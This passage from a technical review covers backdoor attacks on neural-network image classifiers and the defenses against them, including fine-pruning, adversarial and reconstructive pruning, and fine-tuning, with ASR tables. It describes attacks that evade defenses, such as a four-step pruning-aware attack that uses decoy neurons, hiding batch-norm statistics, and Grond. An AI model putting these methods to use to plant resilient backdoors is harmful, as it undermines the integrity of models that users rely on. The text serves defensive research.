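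Fine-tuning can also stop a backdoor from working by changing later layers. Suppose the correct answer normally scores 2 points higher than "speed limit", and the backdoor neuron adds 3 points to "speed limit", which is enough to reverse the order. If fine-tuning widens the normal lead to 4 points, the network gives the correct answer even when the neuron fires.

Changes in earlier layers can also reactivate a dormant neuron. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues note that an inactive neuron can recover only if the boundary between its active and inactive states moves, and changes in the neurons that feed it can move that boundary. Once clean inputs activate the neuron, it starts to receive gradients again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the two states in a toy network, where the parameters stay fixed while the ReLU neuron is inactive and change again when it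 becomes active.

Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate can greatly weaken a backdoor, which is some of the best evidence that backdoors are not simply frozen. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned whole image classifiers on clean data while repeatedly raising the learning rate to a high peak and lowering it again. For an attack called Blended, which overlays a faint second image on the whole picture, ASR fell from 99.7% to 8.2%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. If the gradient on every relevant weight were exactly zero, a larger learning rate would have made no difference, because any number times zero is zero. Either the backdoor neurons were receiving small gradients or the layers around them were changing, but these results don't show which.

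Sha and colleagues also tried to restore a *BadNets* backdoor after fine-tuning had reduced its ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%. Two passes over poisoned data raised the ASR to 93.5%, whereas a network that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar level. Plausibly, the trigger detector was still there and fine-tuning had only cut it off from the output, as in the examples above, but they did not look for such a detector.

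### A rival explanation

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a case where fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor, and their explanation does not involve dormancy. They used the Blended attack on an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. After 100 passes of clean fine-tuning with 5% of the training data, ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

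Zhu and colleagues then measured the gradients in the last convolutional layer on a batch of 256 clean images, at the start of fine-tuning. They ordered the layer's 512 channels by how much the trigger changed their activations. If dormancy protected the backdoor, the channels most closely tied to the trigger should have had much smaller gradients than the others. They found no significant difference, and the gradients were very small in every channel.

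Zhu and colleagues read this as support for their initial hypothesis that fine-tuning has little to correct because the network already gets clean images right. In the equations above, each gradient is a product that includes g. Liu and colleagues argue that the other factors, a and ReLU′(z), are zero for backdoor neurons. On Zhu and colleagues' account, g is close to zero for all neurons, so fine-tuning barely changes the network and the backdoor remains. The measurement covers one attack on one network, and a trigger that spreads over the entire image may well use more ordinary neurons than a sticker does. Still, it is directly relevant to the dormancy argument, and the 2018 paper reported no such measurement.

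The same paper suggests that the face network was not so unusual. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network after each of ten attacks. Afterward, the ASR ranged from about 1% to 94%, and it was below 11% for five of the ten. The ASR of a *BadNets* attack with a single target class fell from 93.8% to 1.7%. Clean fine-tuning seems to remove some backdoors and leave others almost intact, depending largely on the type of attack.

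More clean data does not necessarily help. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) finds that even fine-tuning with all the available clean samples often leaves the weights in a region where the backdoor still works. Fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on clean data, so it doesn't push the weights out of a region where that loss is already low. This explanation doesn't require the backdoor neurons to be dormant either. However, *BAN* (2024), which proposes a defense that adds noise to neurons, still gives the 2018 explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning fails, which is that clean data does not activate the backdoor.

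Fine-tuning on clean data that the network does not yet handle well could separate the two accounts, because it makes g large. A dormant neuron would still get no gradient, but a backdoor that had survived only because there was nothing left to learn should weaken. Sha and colleagues come close to this test with image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for a separate classifier. If users freeze a backdoored encoder and train only the new classifier, most attacks survive. When Sha and colleagues instead fine-tuned the encoder and classifier together on a new dataset, ASR fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after a single pass. That favors the lack-of-error explanation for this attack, although changes in the layers around a dormant neuron could have had the same effect.

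## 2018: An attack that shares neurons, and fine-pruning as the answer

Pruning by activation fails if a backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs also activate, because the defender prunes those neurons last. Liu and colleagues built an attack that deliberately places the backdoor in such neurons.

### Training the backdoor into a smaller network

The pruning-aware attack has four steps.

1. Train the network on clean data.
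2. Prune neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The attacker chooses how many.
3. Train the pruned network on poisoned data. If clean accuracy or ASR stays too low, put one neuron back and train again.
4. Put the remaining pruned neurons back with their old weights, and lower their biases so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

Step 3 forces the two behaviors to share neurons, because it leaves the backdoor few or no idle ones. Step 4 is necessary because the user specified the architecture and would notice a smaller layer. The lower biases presumably make up for changes elsewhere in the network during step 3. For example, if a restored neuron's sum would now reach 2 on some clean images, lowering its bias by 3 keeps it inactive.

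The restored neurons serve as decoys. They have the lowest activations in the layer, so the defender prunes them first, but the backdoor doesn't use them. They would have the same weights and also be dormant in an honestly trained network, so the defender has no reason to suspect them.

Liu and colleagues tried the attack on the same face, speech and traffic-sign tasks. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both activated the same remaining neurons. In the speech network, all the activity was in 15% of the layer, or about 38 of its 256 channels, and in the traffic-sign network it was in 3%.

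When Liu and colleagues pruned the face network, ASR stayed high until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. This is plausibly because telling 1,283 people apart takes nearly all of the active neurons, while labeling everyone in sunglasses as the same person takes only a few. In the speech network, clean accuracy and ASR fell together. Bringing ASR down to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign network, ASR remained high even as pruning lowered clean accuracy. A defender who stops after losing 4% of clean accuracy would therefore remove the decoys and keep a working backdoor.

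### How a busy neuron can carry a backdoor

These networks show that a backdoor does not need neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, although ordinary poisoned training had produced such neurons in 2017 and 2018. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a backdoor could work without them, but they did not test which one their networks used.

A backdoor can suppress a neuron that clean inputs activate. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on stop signs and 0 on speed-limit signs, and the classifier outputs "stop" when the activation is above 2 and "speed limit" otherwise. If a sticker lowers the activation on a stop sign to 0, the classifier outputs "speed limit" without the sticker activating any neuron. Pruning this neuron would not remove the backdoor, since the classifier would then output "speed limit" for every sign.

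A backdoor can also depend on how strongly a neuron fires, because the output of a ReLU neuron has no upper limit. Let s be 1 for a speed-limit sign and 0 for a stop sign, let t be 1 if there is a sticker, and let the neuron compute

a = ReLU(1 + 2s + 4t)

The neuron's activation is 1 on a clean stop sign, 3 on a clean speed-limit sign and 5 on a stickered stop sign. If the classifier outputs "speed limit" whenever the activation is above 2, it gets every clean sign right and the backdoor always works. The neuron is active on every input, so a search for dormant neurons would miss it.

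The evidence that clean and backdoor behavior share neurons comes from the last convolutional layer, the one Liu and colleagues pruned. The attack defeats a defender who prunes that layer, but dormant backdoor neurons may still exist in other layers. In this example, a neuron in the next layer that computed ReLU(a − 4) would be inactive on both clean signs and active on the stickered one.

### Pruning first, then fine-tuning

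Liu and colleagues settled on fine-pruning, which prunes the network as before and then fine-tunes what is left on clean data. Against an ordinary attack, pruning removes the dormant backdoor neurons, which get no gradient from clean data, and fine-tuning repairs the damage to clean accuracy. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only the decoys, but the backdoor is in neurons that clean inputs activate, so fine-tuning can change their weights.

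The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent.

| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Face, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic sign, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
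| Traffic sign, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised the accuracy of the two traffic-sign networks by 2.4 and 5.4 points. That rise may have little to do with removing a backdoor, since extra training can improve any network that had not finished learning. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied fine-pruning and two related defenses to image classifiers without a working backdoor. Classifiers originally trained at a constant learning rate gained 1.84 points on average, while those trained with a gradually decreasing rate lost 0.78.

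The face results provide little evidence about the combination, since fine-tuning alone had already removed both backdoors. The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the ASR of the pruning-aware one, and removing the decoys first made only a small further difference.

The speech results are harder to explain. If clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons, fine-tuning should work better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, but it left a higher ASR (52.0% compared with 43.5%). If pruning removes only decoys, which are inactive on every kind of input, it should not affect the backdoor, yet fine-pruning brought ASR to zero. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker, but that is not true of this network. Perhaps pruning removed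 shared neurons as well as decoys, and fine-tuning then restored the clean accuracy lost as a result.

### Why sharing does not guarantee repair

Fine-tuning can also fail on a neuron that clean inputs activate. In the example above, the sticker acts through the weight 4, which multiplies the input t. The gradient on an incoming weight is proportional to its input, and t is 0 on every clean sign, so this weight gets no gradient even though the neuron is always active. Fine-tuning could still weaken the backdoor by changing other weights, but the classifier already gets every clean sign right, so there is little error to change them.

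Later experiments suggest that mixing clean and backdoor behavior can protect a backdoor from fine-tuning. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the share of poisoned images in the training data of an 18-layer classifier. Fine-tuning worked when the share was 10% or more. At 1%, fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a *BadNets* attack only from 100% to 99.83%.

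To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the features that the network passes to its final layer under the whole-image Blended attack. With 10% poisoning, triggered images formed a separate cluster, while with 1% they were mixed with clean images of the attacker's target class. So fine-tuning succeeded when the triggered images were separate from the clean ones and failed when they were mixed, the reverse of what the 2018 explanation would suggest. The plots are only suggestive, because they reduce many dimensions to two and because similar features are not quite the same as shared neurons.

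Min and colleagues also replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it, and fine-tuned all the earlier layers. This forced the features to change and reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* attack at 1% poisoning to 3.18%, while clean accuracy fell by about 3 points. Clean training could evidently change the weights that carried the backdoor once the network had errors to correct.

Liu and colleagues poisoned roughly a tenth or more of the training data in the ordinary attacks they reproduced, which may partly explain why fine-tuning worked as well as it did in 2018.

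### The defender's choice

Since fine-tuning alone sometimes works, Liu and colleagues had to justify the extra pruning step. They treated the choice as a game in which the defender picks a defense and the attacker picks an attack. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR, and whatever the defender loses the attacker gains. For the speech network, the utilities are:

| Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
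|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is better in both columns, by 0.413 and 0.518, so the defender should choose it whichever attack is used. The attacker's best reply is then the ordinary attack, which leaves the defender with a utility of 0.968. Pruning alone would be a poor choice. Reducing ASR to 13% leaves a utility of about 0.82 against the ordinary attack, but only about 0.31 against the pruning-aware attack, because pruning then damages clean accuracy.

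For traffic signs, the same calculation gives fine-tuning −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning again scores higher, at 0.585 and 0.508. For faces, the two defenses tie against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning scores 0.001 higher against the pruning-aware one. Pruning therefore helps the defender a lot in two of the three networks and does almost no harm in the third.

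Subtracting ASR from accuracy weights the two equally, which is arbitrary. A user who thinks an attack is unlikely might care much more about clean accuracy. The weighting hardly matters for the speech network, because accuracy is only 0.2 points lower after fine-pruning than after fine-tuning. Fine-pruning is the better choice there if a one-point reduction in ASR is worth more than about 1/200 of a point of accuracy.

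Fine-pruning can reduce accuracy much more when clean data is scarce. On classifiers with no backdoor, Xu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A user who fine-prunes a network without knowing whether it has a backdoor loses accuracy either way, and the game leaves that case out.

### Shared neurons without a special attack

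The pruning-aware attack requires an attacker who controls training and knows about the defense. Two years later, Veldanda and Garg, a co-author of the fine-pruning paper, found in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) that fine-pruning can fail without either condition. They trained backdoored networks with a range of learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights and other settings, and in some of them clean inputs activated the backdoor neurons too. In one face recognizer with a sunglasses trigger, fine-pruning lowered ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. It brought ASR below 20% in only one of nine backdoored networks.

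They attribute the failure on the face recognizer to the training settings, but the architecture may have changed as well. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which all three fine-pruning authors co-wrote, reports identical starting figures for its sunglasses network. It lists that network's design as Network in Network, whereas the 2018 face recognizer used DeepID.

The two papers report very different results from fine-pruning on what appear to be the same networks. The table again lists clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

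| Network and trigger | No defense | Fine-pruning, Veldanda and Garg | Fine-pruning, Veldanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.9 / 100.0 | 97.2 / 96.0 | 91.4 / 30.1 |
| Faces, lipstick | 97.2 / 91.5 | 97.9 / 90.5 | 91.6 / 1.7 |
| German traffic signs, sticky note | 95.5 / 99.8 | 94.6 / 99.7 | 92.3 / 24.1 |

Veldanda and colleagues say they did their best to optimize each competing defense, so they probably pruned further. Their fine-pruning removed much more of each backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 7 points. They report that pruning neurons shared by clean and triggered inputs caused large accuracy losses that retraining could not recover. Wang and colleagues had also seen performance drop rapidly when they applied fine-pruning to a model for German traffic signs. Fine-pruning could only partly separate these backdoors from the network's clean behavior,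 and how much of a backdoor remained depended on how much accuracy the defender would give up. Veldanda and colleagues dropped the pruning step from their own defense, which begins by retraining the network at a high learning rate on clean images with added random noise.

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) found more direct evidence of sharing. They removed the filters of backdoored 18-layer classifiers one at a time and measured how much each removal raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some filters raised both losses, so the network was using those filters for both behaviors. This held for networks backdoored with *BadNets* and five other attacks, none of them designed to evade pruning.

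Li and colleagues call these filters hybrid and assume that different weights inside each one serve the clean task and the backdoor. If so, a defender might be able to separate the two by editing individual weights when removing whole filters does too much damage. But they measured whole filters, so their results do not test that assumption.

### Limits of the 2018 defense

On traffic signs, fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 28.8% for the ordinary attack and 36.6% for the pruning-aware one. Both are well above the rate of about 9% that a sticker alone causes in a network without a backdoor.

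Traffic signs are still difficult for this kind of defense. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) attacked three modern object detectors, making them mislabel or miss signs. They then tried fine-tuning, pruning, fine-pruning and a newer variant of fine-tuning, using 100 clean images. The best of the four left a median ASR of 65.3%. Their own method, which alters clean images to provoke backdoor-like errors and trains the detector to correct them, reached 3.7%.

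Liu and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons. They note that the defense might not apply to recurrent networks, which were then common in language processing. Researchers have since tried it on very different models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for example, uses fine-pruning as a baseline for models that process both images and text. This baseline prunes up to 95% of one module, the adapter, stopping before clean performance drops by more than 2.5%, and then fine-tunes the rest.

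Liu and colleagues also could not guarantee that fine-pruning would work against every attacker, even on the networks they studied. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker has chosen. If those weights are near a local minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still works, fine-tuning may settle there. Later attacks did find ways to survive pruning defenses. Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but left open how much noise would be enough. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the defender would have to train it from scratch.

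## 2019 to 2025: Other ways to find backdoor neurons, and backdoors that pruning misses

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on particular neurons and that those neurons are dormant on clean inputs. After 2018, most researchers working on image classifiers kept the first assumption and looked for better ways to find the neurons. Many still described backdoor neurons as dormant, but they no longer ranked neurons by average activation to find them.

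### Provoking the backdoor without the trigger

Gu and colleagues had amplified neurons that they already knew responded to the sticker. *ABS*, short for artificial brain stimulation (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), uses amplification to search for backdoor neurons without needing the trigger. The defender runs a clean image through the network, sets one internal neuron to a range of activation levels, and records how the output scores change. A neuron is suspicious if stimulating it strongly raises the score of one label whatever the image shows. The defender then tries to reconstruct a trigger that exploits the suspicious neuron. With one clean image per label, the detection rate was above 90% in most of the cases tested.

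ABS measures a neuron's effect on the output, so it can find a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean images. But it might miss a backdoor that needs several neurons to fire together, because it stimulates them one at a time.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturbed all the neurons at once. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, kept every δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and chose the values that most increased the loss on clean images. They did this to three ResNet-18 classifiers, two with backdoors and one without. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one. Most of their wrong predictions were the attacker's label, although none of the images contained a trigger.

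Their defense, adversarial neuron pruning, removes the neurons responsible. It solves

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here L is the loss on clean images, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and m is a mask with one entry between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The operation ⊙ multiplies every weight of a neuron by that neuron's mask entry. The first term is the ordinary loss of the masked network, and the second is its loss under the worst disturbance within the allowed range. Lowering a neuron's mask entry reduces the second term if disturbing that neuron causes many mistakes, but raises the first term if the network needs the neuron for clean images. α sets the balance between the two terms.

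The defender alternates between a step that worsens the disturbance and a step that adjusts the mask, then prunes every neuron whose mask entry has fallen below 0.2. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2, ε = 0.4 and 500 clean images. Pruning reduced the ASR of a *BadNets* attack from 99.97% to 0.45% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 90.2%, without fine-tuning. When they set α to 1, which removes the disturbance, no mask entry came close to zero and the ASR stayed high throughout the optimization.

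Wu and Wang explain their result by assuming that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images and that the disturbance activates them. Suppose clean images contribute 1 to a neuron's sum and its bias is −1.3. The sum is −0.3, so the neuron is off. Scaling the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6 gives 1.4 − 0.78 = 0.62, and the neuron fires. But this works only for neurons that are fairly close to firing. The example neuron from the fine-tuning discussion, ReLU(2t − 1), receives nothing through its weight when t is 0. Scaling its bias by 0.6 leaves its sum at −0.6, so it stays off unless changes in earlier neurons raise t. The method therefore does not depend on dormancy, and complete dormancy could make a neuron harder to find.

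The defense *BAN* uses the same kind of disturbance to detect backdoored networks. The effect varied a lot between random starting points, so *BAN* also isolates the features a network doesn't need for clean images and checks whether those features alone lead to the attacker's label.

### Looking for an oversized response

A small sticker can change a classifier's answer only if something in the network responds to it strongly. Channel Lipschitz pruning (2022) is a way of looking for such a response in the weights, without any images. For a single ReLU neuron, the relevant fact is that

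|ReLU(w·x′ + b) − ReLU(w·x + b)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x′ − x‖

where x and x′ are the inputs with and without the trigger and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The length of w limits how much the neuron can amplify a change. The defender computes a similar upper bound for every channel and prunes channels whose bound is unusually high.

How well this works seems to depend on the network. Xu and Koffas (2025) found in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that it lowered the ASR of the Blended attack from 100% to 0.54%. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* that it left the ASR of the same type of attack at 99.74%. They suggest that the bound works only when a convolution is combined with a normalization layer in a particular way. They used a variant of ResNet-18 that normalizes before each convolution,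 whereas Xu and Koffas used the standard design, which normalizes afterward. The two studies also poisoned different shares of the training data, so the design may not fully explain the difference.

Li and colleagues, who found filters serving both clean and backdoor behavior, also found some direct evidence that backdoor filters have large weights. Among filters that mattered equally for clean images, most backdoor filters had larger weights than the clean ones. However, they report that some more advanced attacks may produce backdoor filters with small weights, which a search for large weights would miss.

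Two other methods from 2022 use pre-activations, which are a neuron's sums before the ReLU function. Triggered images can push a backdoor neuron's pre-activations into a cluster separate from those of clean images. In one method, entropy-based pruning, the defender looks for these two clusters in data that includes triggered images, without knowing which images they are. A single bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same spread, so the defender prunes neurons with unusually low entropy.

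The other method, BatchNorm-based pruning, requires only clean images. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel's sums during training. If the training data included triggered images, the stored values reflect them. Suppose a channel's sums average 0 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. If 10% of the training images were triggered, the stored mean is 0.8 and the stored variance about 6.8. The defender measures a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and prunes the channel because these differ from the stored values. On a *BadNets* network, this reduced ASR from 100% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 93.9% to 93.6%.

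The mismatch shrinks when the attacker poisons less data. At 1% poisoning, the same channel would have a stored mean of 0.08 and a variance of about 1.6. At that rate, both methods left the ASR above 20% for Refool, an attack that uses a faint reflection as its trigger. An attacker with access to the finished network can also replace the stored values with ones that match clean data and adjust other parameters so that the network computes the same function. This hides the channel from BatchNorm-based pruning and leaves the backdoor intact.

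### Unlearning clean behavior

A defender can also look for backdoor neurons by damaging the whole network and finding which filters it recovers best without. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first trained a backdoored network to raise its loss on 500 clean images until it did no better than guessing. They then froze the damaged weights and learned a mask with one entry per filter, choosing the values that best restored accuracy on the same images. They suspected the filters whose entries fell close to zero and pruned these from the original network.

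The recovery step can only turn whole filters down, so it has much less freedom than the damage step. Li, Lyu and colleagues argue that the network therefore has to reuse its backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features, which exposes those neurons. There may be a simpler explanation. They report that the damaged network tends to give the attacker's label to every clean image. If the network can improve only by turning filters down, the obvious ones to turn down are those that push toward that label. Under either explanation, both steps are necessary. Learning the mask without first damaging the network did not lower ASR, and giving the recovery step as much freedom as the damage step barely affected the backdoor features.

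Lin and colleagues took their signal from the damage step alone. For each neuron, they added up how far its weights moved:

change = Σ |weight after unlearning − weight before|

Lin and colleagues unlearned clean images in one copy of a network and triggered images in another. The neurons that changed most in the first copy also tended to change most in the second, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger can rank neurons by how much they change when clean images are unlearned. They selected the 15% of neurons that changed most, set 70% of the weights in that group to zero, starting with the weights that changed most, and fine-tuned the network with an added penalty on large gradients. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 2.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.7%.

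Lin and colleagues also found evidence against using dormancy to find these neurons. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network, the neurons that changed most tended to have high activations on triggered images and, to some extent, on clean images. A defender who pruned the least active neurons first would reach them late. Lin and colleagues also compared each method's ranking of neurons with a ranking by how much the real trigger changed each neuron. The ranking by weight change matched best, ahead of those based on average activation and the signals used in channel Lipschitz, adversarial and reconstructive pruning.

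Lin and colleagues found that zeroing individual weights did less harm to clean accuracy than zeroing whole neurons. They compared the two before fine-tuning, at the point where ASR first fell to 0.05% or less. For four attacks, zeroing individual weights kept clean accuracy 6 to 11 points higher. This supports the suggestion that some neurons contain separate weights for clean and backdoor behavior, so editing weights can isolate a backdoor better than pruning neurons.

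Fine-tuning afterward restored most of the lost accuracy but also brought back a little of the backdoor. With ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR of Blended rose from 0% to 6.4%. Since the fine-tuning used no trigger, some of the backdoor must have survived outside the deleted weights.

### How few neurons are enough

The newer methods put a fairly tight limit on how few neurons a backdoor depends on, which the 2018 fine-pruning experiments could not do. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, counting each channel as one. The next table shows how many of these each of three methods had to prune to bring ASR below 10% on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

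| Attack | Entropy-based pruning | BatchNorm-based pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, one target label | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *BadNets*, target depends on the true label | 7 | 10 | 235 |
| Blended | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Clean-label (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 19 | 71 | 256 |
| Refool | 79 | 6 | 186 |
| Input-aware (a different pattern for each image) | 10 | 6 | 36 |
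| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 43 | 13 | 3 |

Each figure is an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller set. With the best method in each row, pruning 2 to 19 neurons (at most 0.4% of the network) was enough, and clean accuracy stayed at 93.7% or higher. By the definitions used here, all seven backdoors were causally concentrated and separable by pruning, including Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image, and two attacks without a fixed pattern.

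A backdoor can involve many neurons even if disabling two of them stops it. Many neurons may help to recognize a warped image and pass the result through a few others, so pruning those few is enough. The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang pruned two neurons in the second layer and reduced ASR to 0.43%. In the fully connected layer, pruning 150 neurons still left an ASR of 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy from about 99% to 92.5%.

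Defenders usually remove more neurons than they need to, because they can't measure ASR. Li, Lyu and colleagues used reconstructive pruning to remove as many neurons as clean accuracy allowed. They removed 41 from their *BadNets* network, which cut ASR from 100% to 0.20%. Adversarial neuron pruning removed 94 from the same network. Across twelve attacks, reconstructive pruning removed between 28 and 155 neurons, or at most about 3% of the network. It removed the most for an attack that makes the features of triggered images collide with those of clean ones. Against that attack, adversarial neuron pruning removed 199 neurons and still left an ASR of 74.75%, with clean accuracy down from 94.7% to 82.0%. Reconstructive pruning reduced the ASR to 1.8%, so the backdoor was still fairly concentrated, but one good search method had failed to locate it.

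### Fine-pruning against newer triggers

Four studies tested fine-pruning on versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Every attack had an ASR of about 90% or more beforehand, and the table shows the ASR afterward.

| | Wu and Wang | Li, Lyu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Xu and Koffas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images available | 500 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| *BadNets*, ASR (%) | 5.3 | 15.1 | 57.1 | 71.7 |
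| Blended, ASR (%) | 65.4 | 68.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Input-aware, ASR (%) | 20.7 | 41.7 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| WaNet, ASR (%) | not tested | 68.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that pruning the most dormant neurons is not accurate enough against advanced attacks. The results in their own column fit that conclusion, but in the two columns on the right, the defense removed the advanced attacks while the simple patch still worked. A trigger that varies from image to image is therefore not enough by itself to defeat fine-pruning. The amount of clean data and other settings differ between the two pairs of studies, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results.

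Low scores in this table are also weak evidence that the backdoor neurons were dormant. Fine-tuning without any pruning reduced the input-aware attack's ASR to between 1% and 2.2% in all three studies that tried it. Fine-tuning alone also did better than fine-pruning on average, leaving an ASR of 12.4% compared with 21.3% across the attacks that Wu and Wang tested, 34.8% compared with 54.7% for Lin and colleagues, and 42.7% compared with 56.3% for Xu and Koffas. These comparisons may be partly unfair to fine-pruning, since the two defenses may have used different fine-tuning settings. Even so, they weaken the 2018 argument that adding the pruning step is nearly always better.

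Blended is the only attack that fine-pruning handled badly in all four studies, yet pruning just two neurons stopped it in the experiments that measured the minimum number needed. Those experiments used different networks, but the contrast suggests that fine-pruning failed because it ranked the neurons badly, rather than because the backdoor was spread across many neurons. A defense's failure to find a small set of neurons to prune therefore doesn't rule out that one exists.

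The same caution applies to Marksman, an attack that *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) tested against fine-pruning. Most backdoors allow only one predetermined wrong label for a given image. Marksman lets the attacker choose any label at the time of use, and a separate network generates a faint pattern for that image and label. With 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on four image datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most one point.

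When Doan and colleagues pruned dormant neurons from classifiers backdoored with Marksman, ASR fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every stage. A defender would have ruined the classifier before removing the backdoor. In 2018, a similar result had required an attack designed to withstand pruning. Marksman's training objective does not account for pruning, so a backdoor can apparently avoid dormant neurons without the attacker intending it.

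One possible reason is that the trigger generator and the classifier learn together. Doan and colleagues conjecture that the generator approximates adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool even a classifier without a backdoor. Such a trigger could work by activating the features that normally indicate the chosen label, which would also be active on clean images of that class. They did not test this by examining individual neurons, and they ranked neurons for pruning only by dormancy.

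### Removing the neurons that stand out

Xu and Koffas made the broadest comparison of these attacks and defenses, with 12 existing attacks and 17 defenses. They measured each channel's trigger-activated change, which is the average distance between its output on a clean image and its output on the same image with the trigger:

change = average over x of ‖f(x) − f(x with trigger)‖

Backdoored networks had channels with much higher values than those in clean networks. The backdoor was therefore visible in the network's parameters even when the attack used a trigger people can't see or was designed to make the internal features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. Each of the 12 attacks also failed against at least one defense based on pruning or fine-tuning.

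They then built an attack, Grond, in which the attacker controls training and keeps any channel from becoming unusually sensitive. The table shows the ASR, in percent, of Grond and some earlier attacks after four pruning defenses.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100.0 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
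| Blended | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 1.6 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 |

Adap-Blend is a version of Blended that mixes the features of triggered and clean images. Only reconstructive pruning removed it, and this lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%, so none of the four methods could cleanly separate that backdoor. Narcissus, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images unchanged, largely survived three of the four. Grond survived all of them, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. It also kept an ASR of at least 80% against five defenses based on fine-tuning. With only 0.5% of the training data poisoned, its ASR after pruning was between 84% and 91%.

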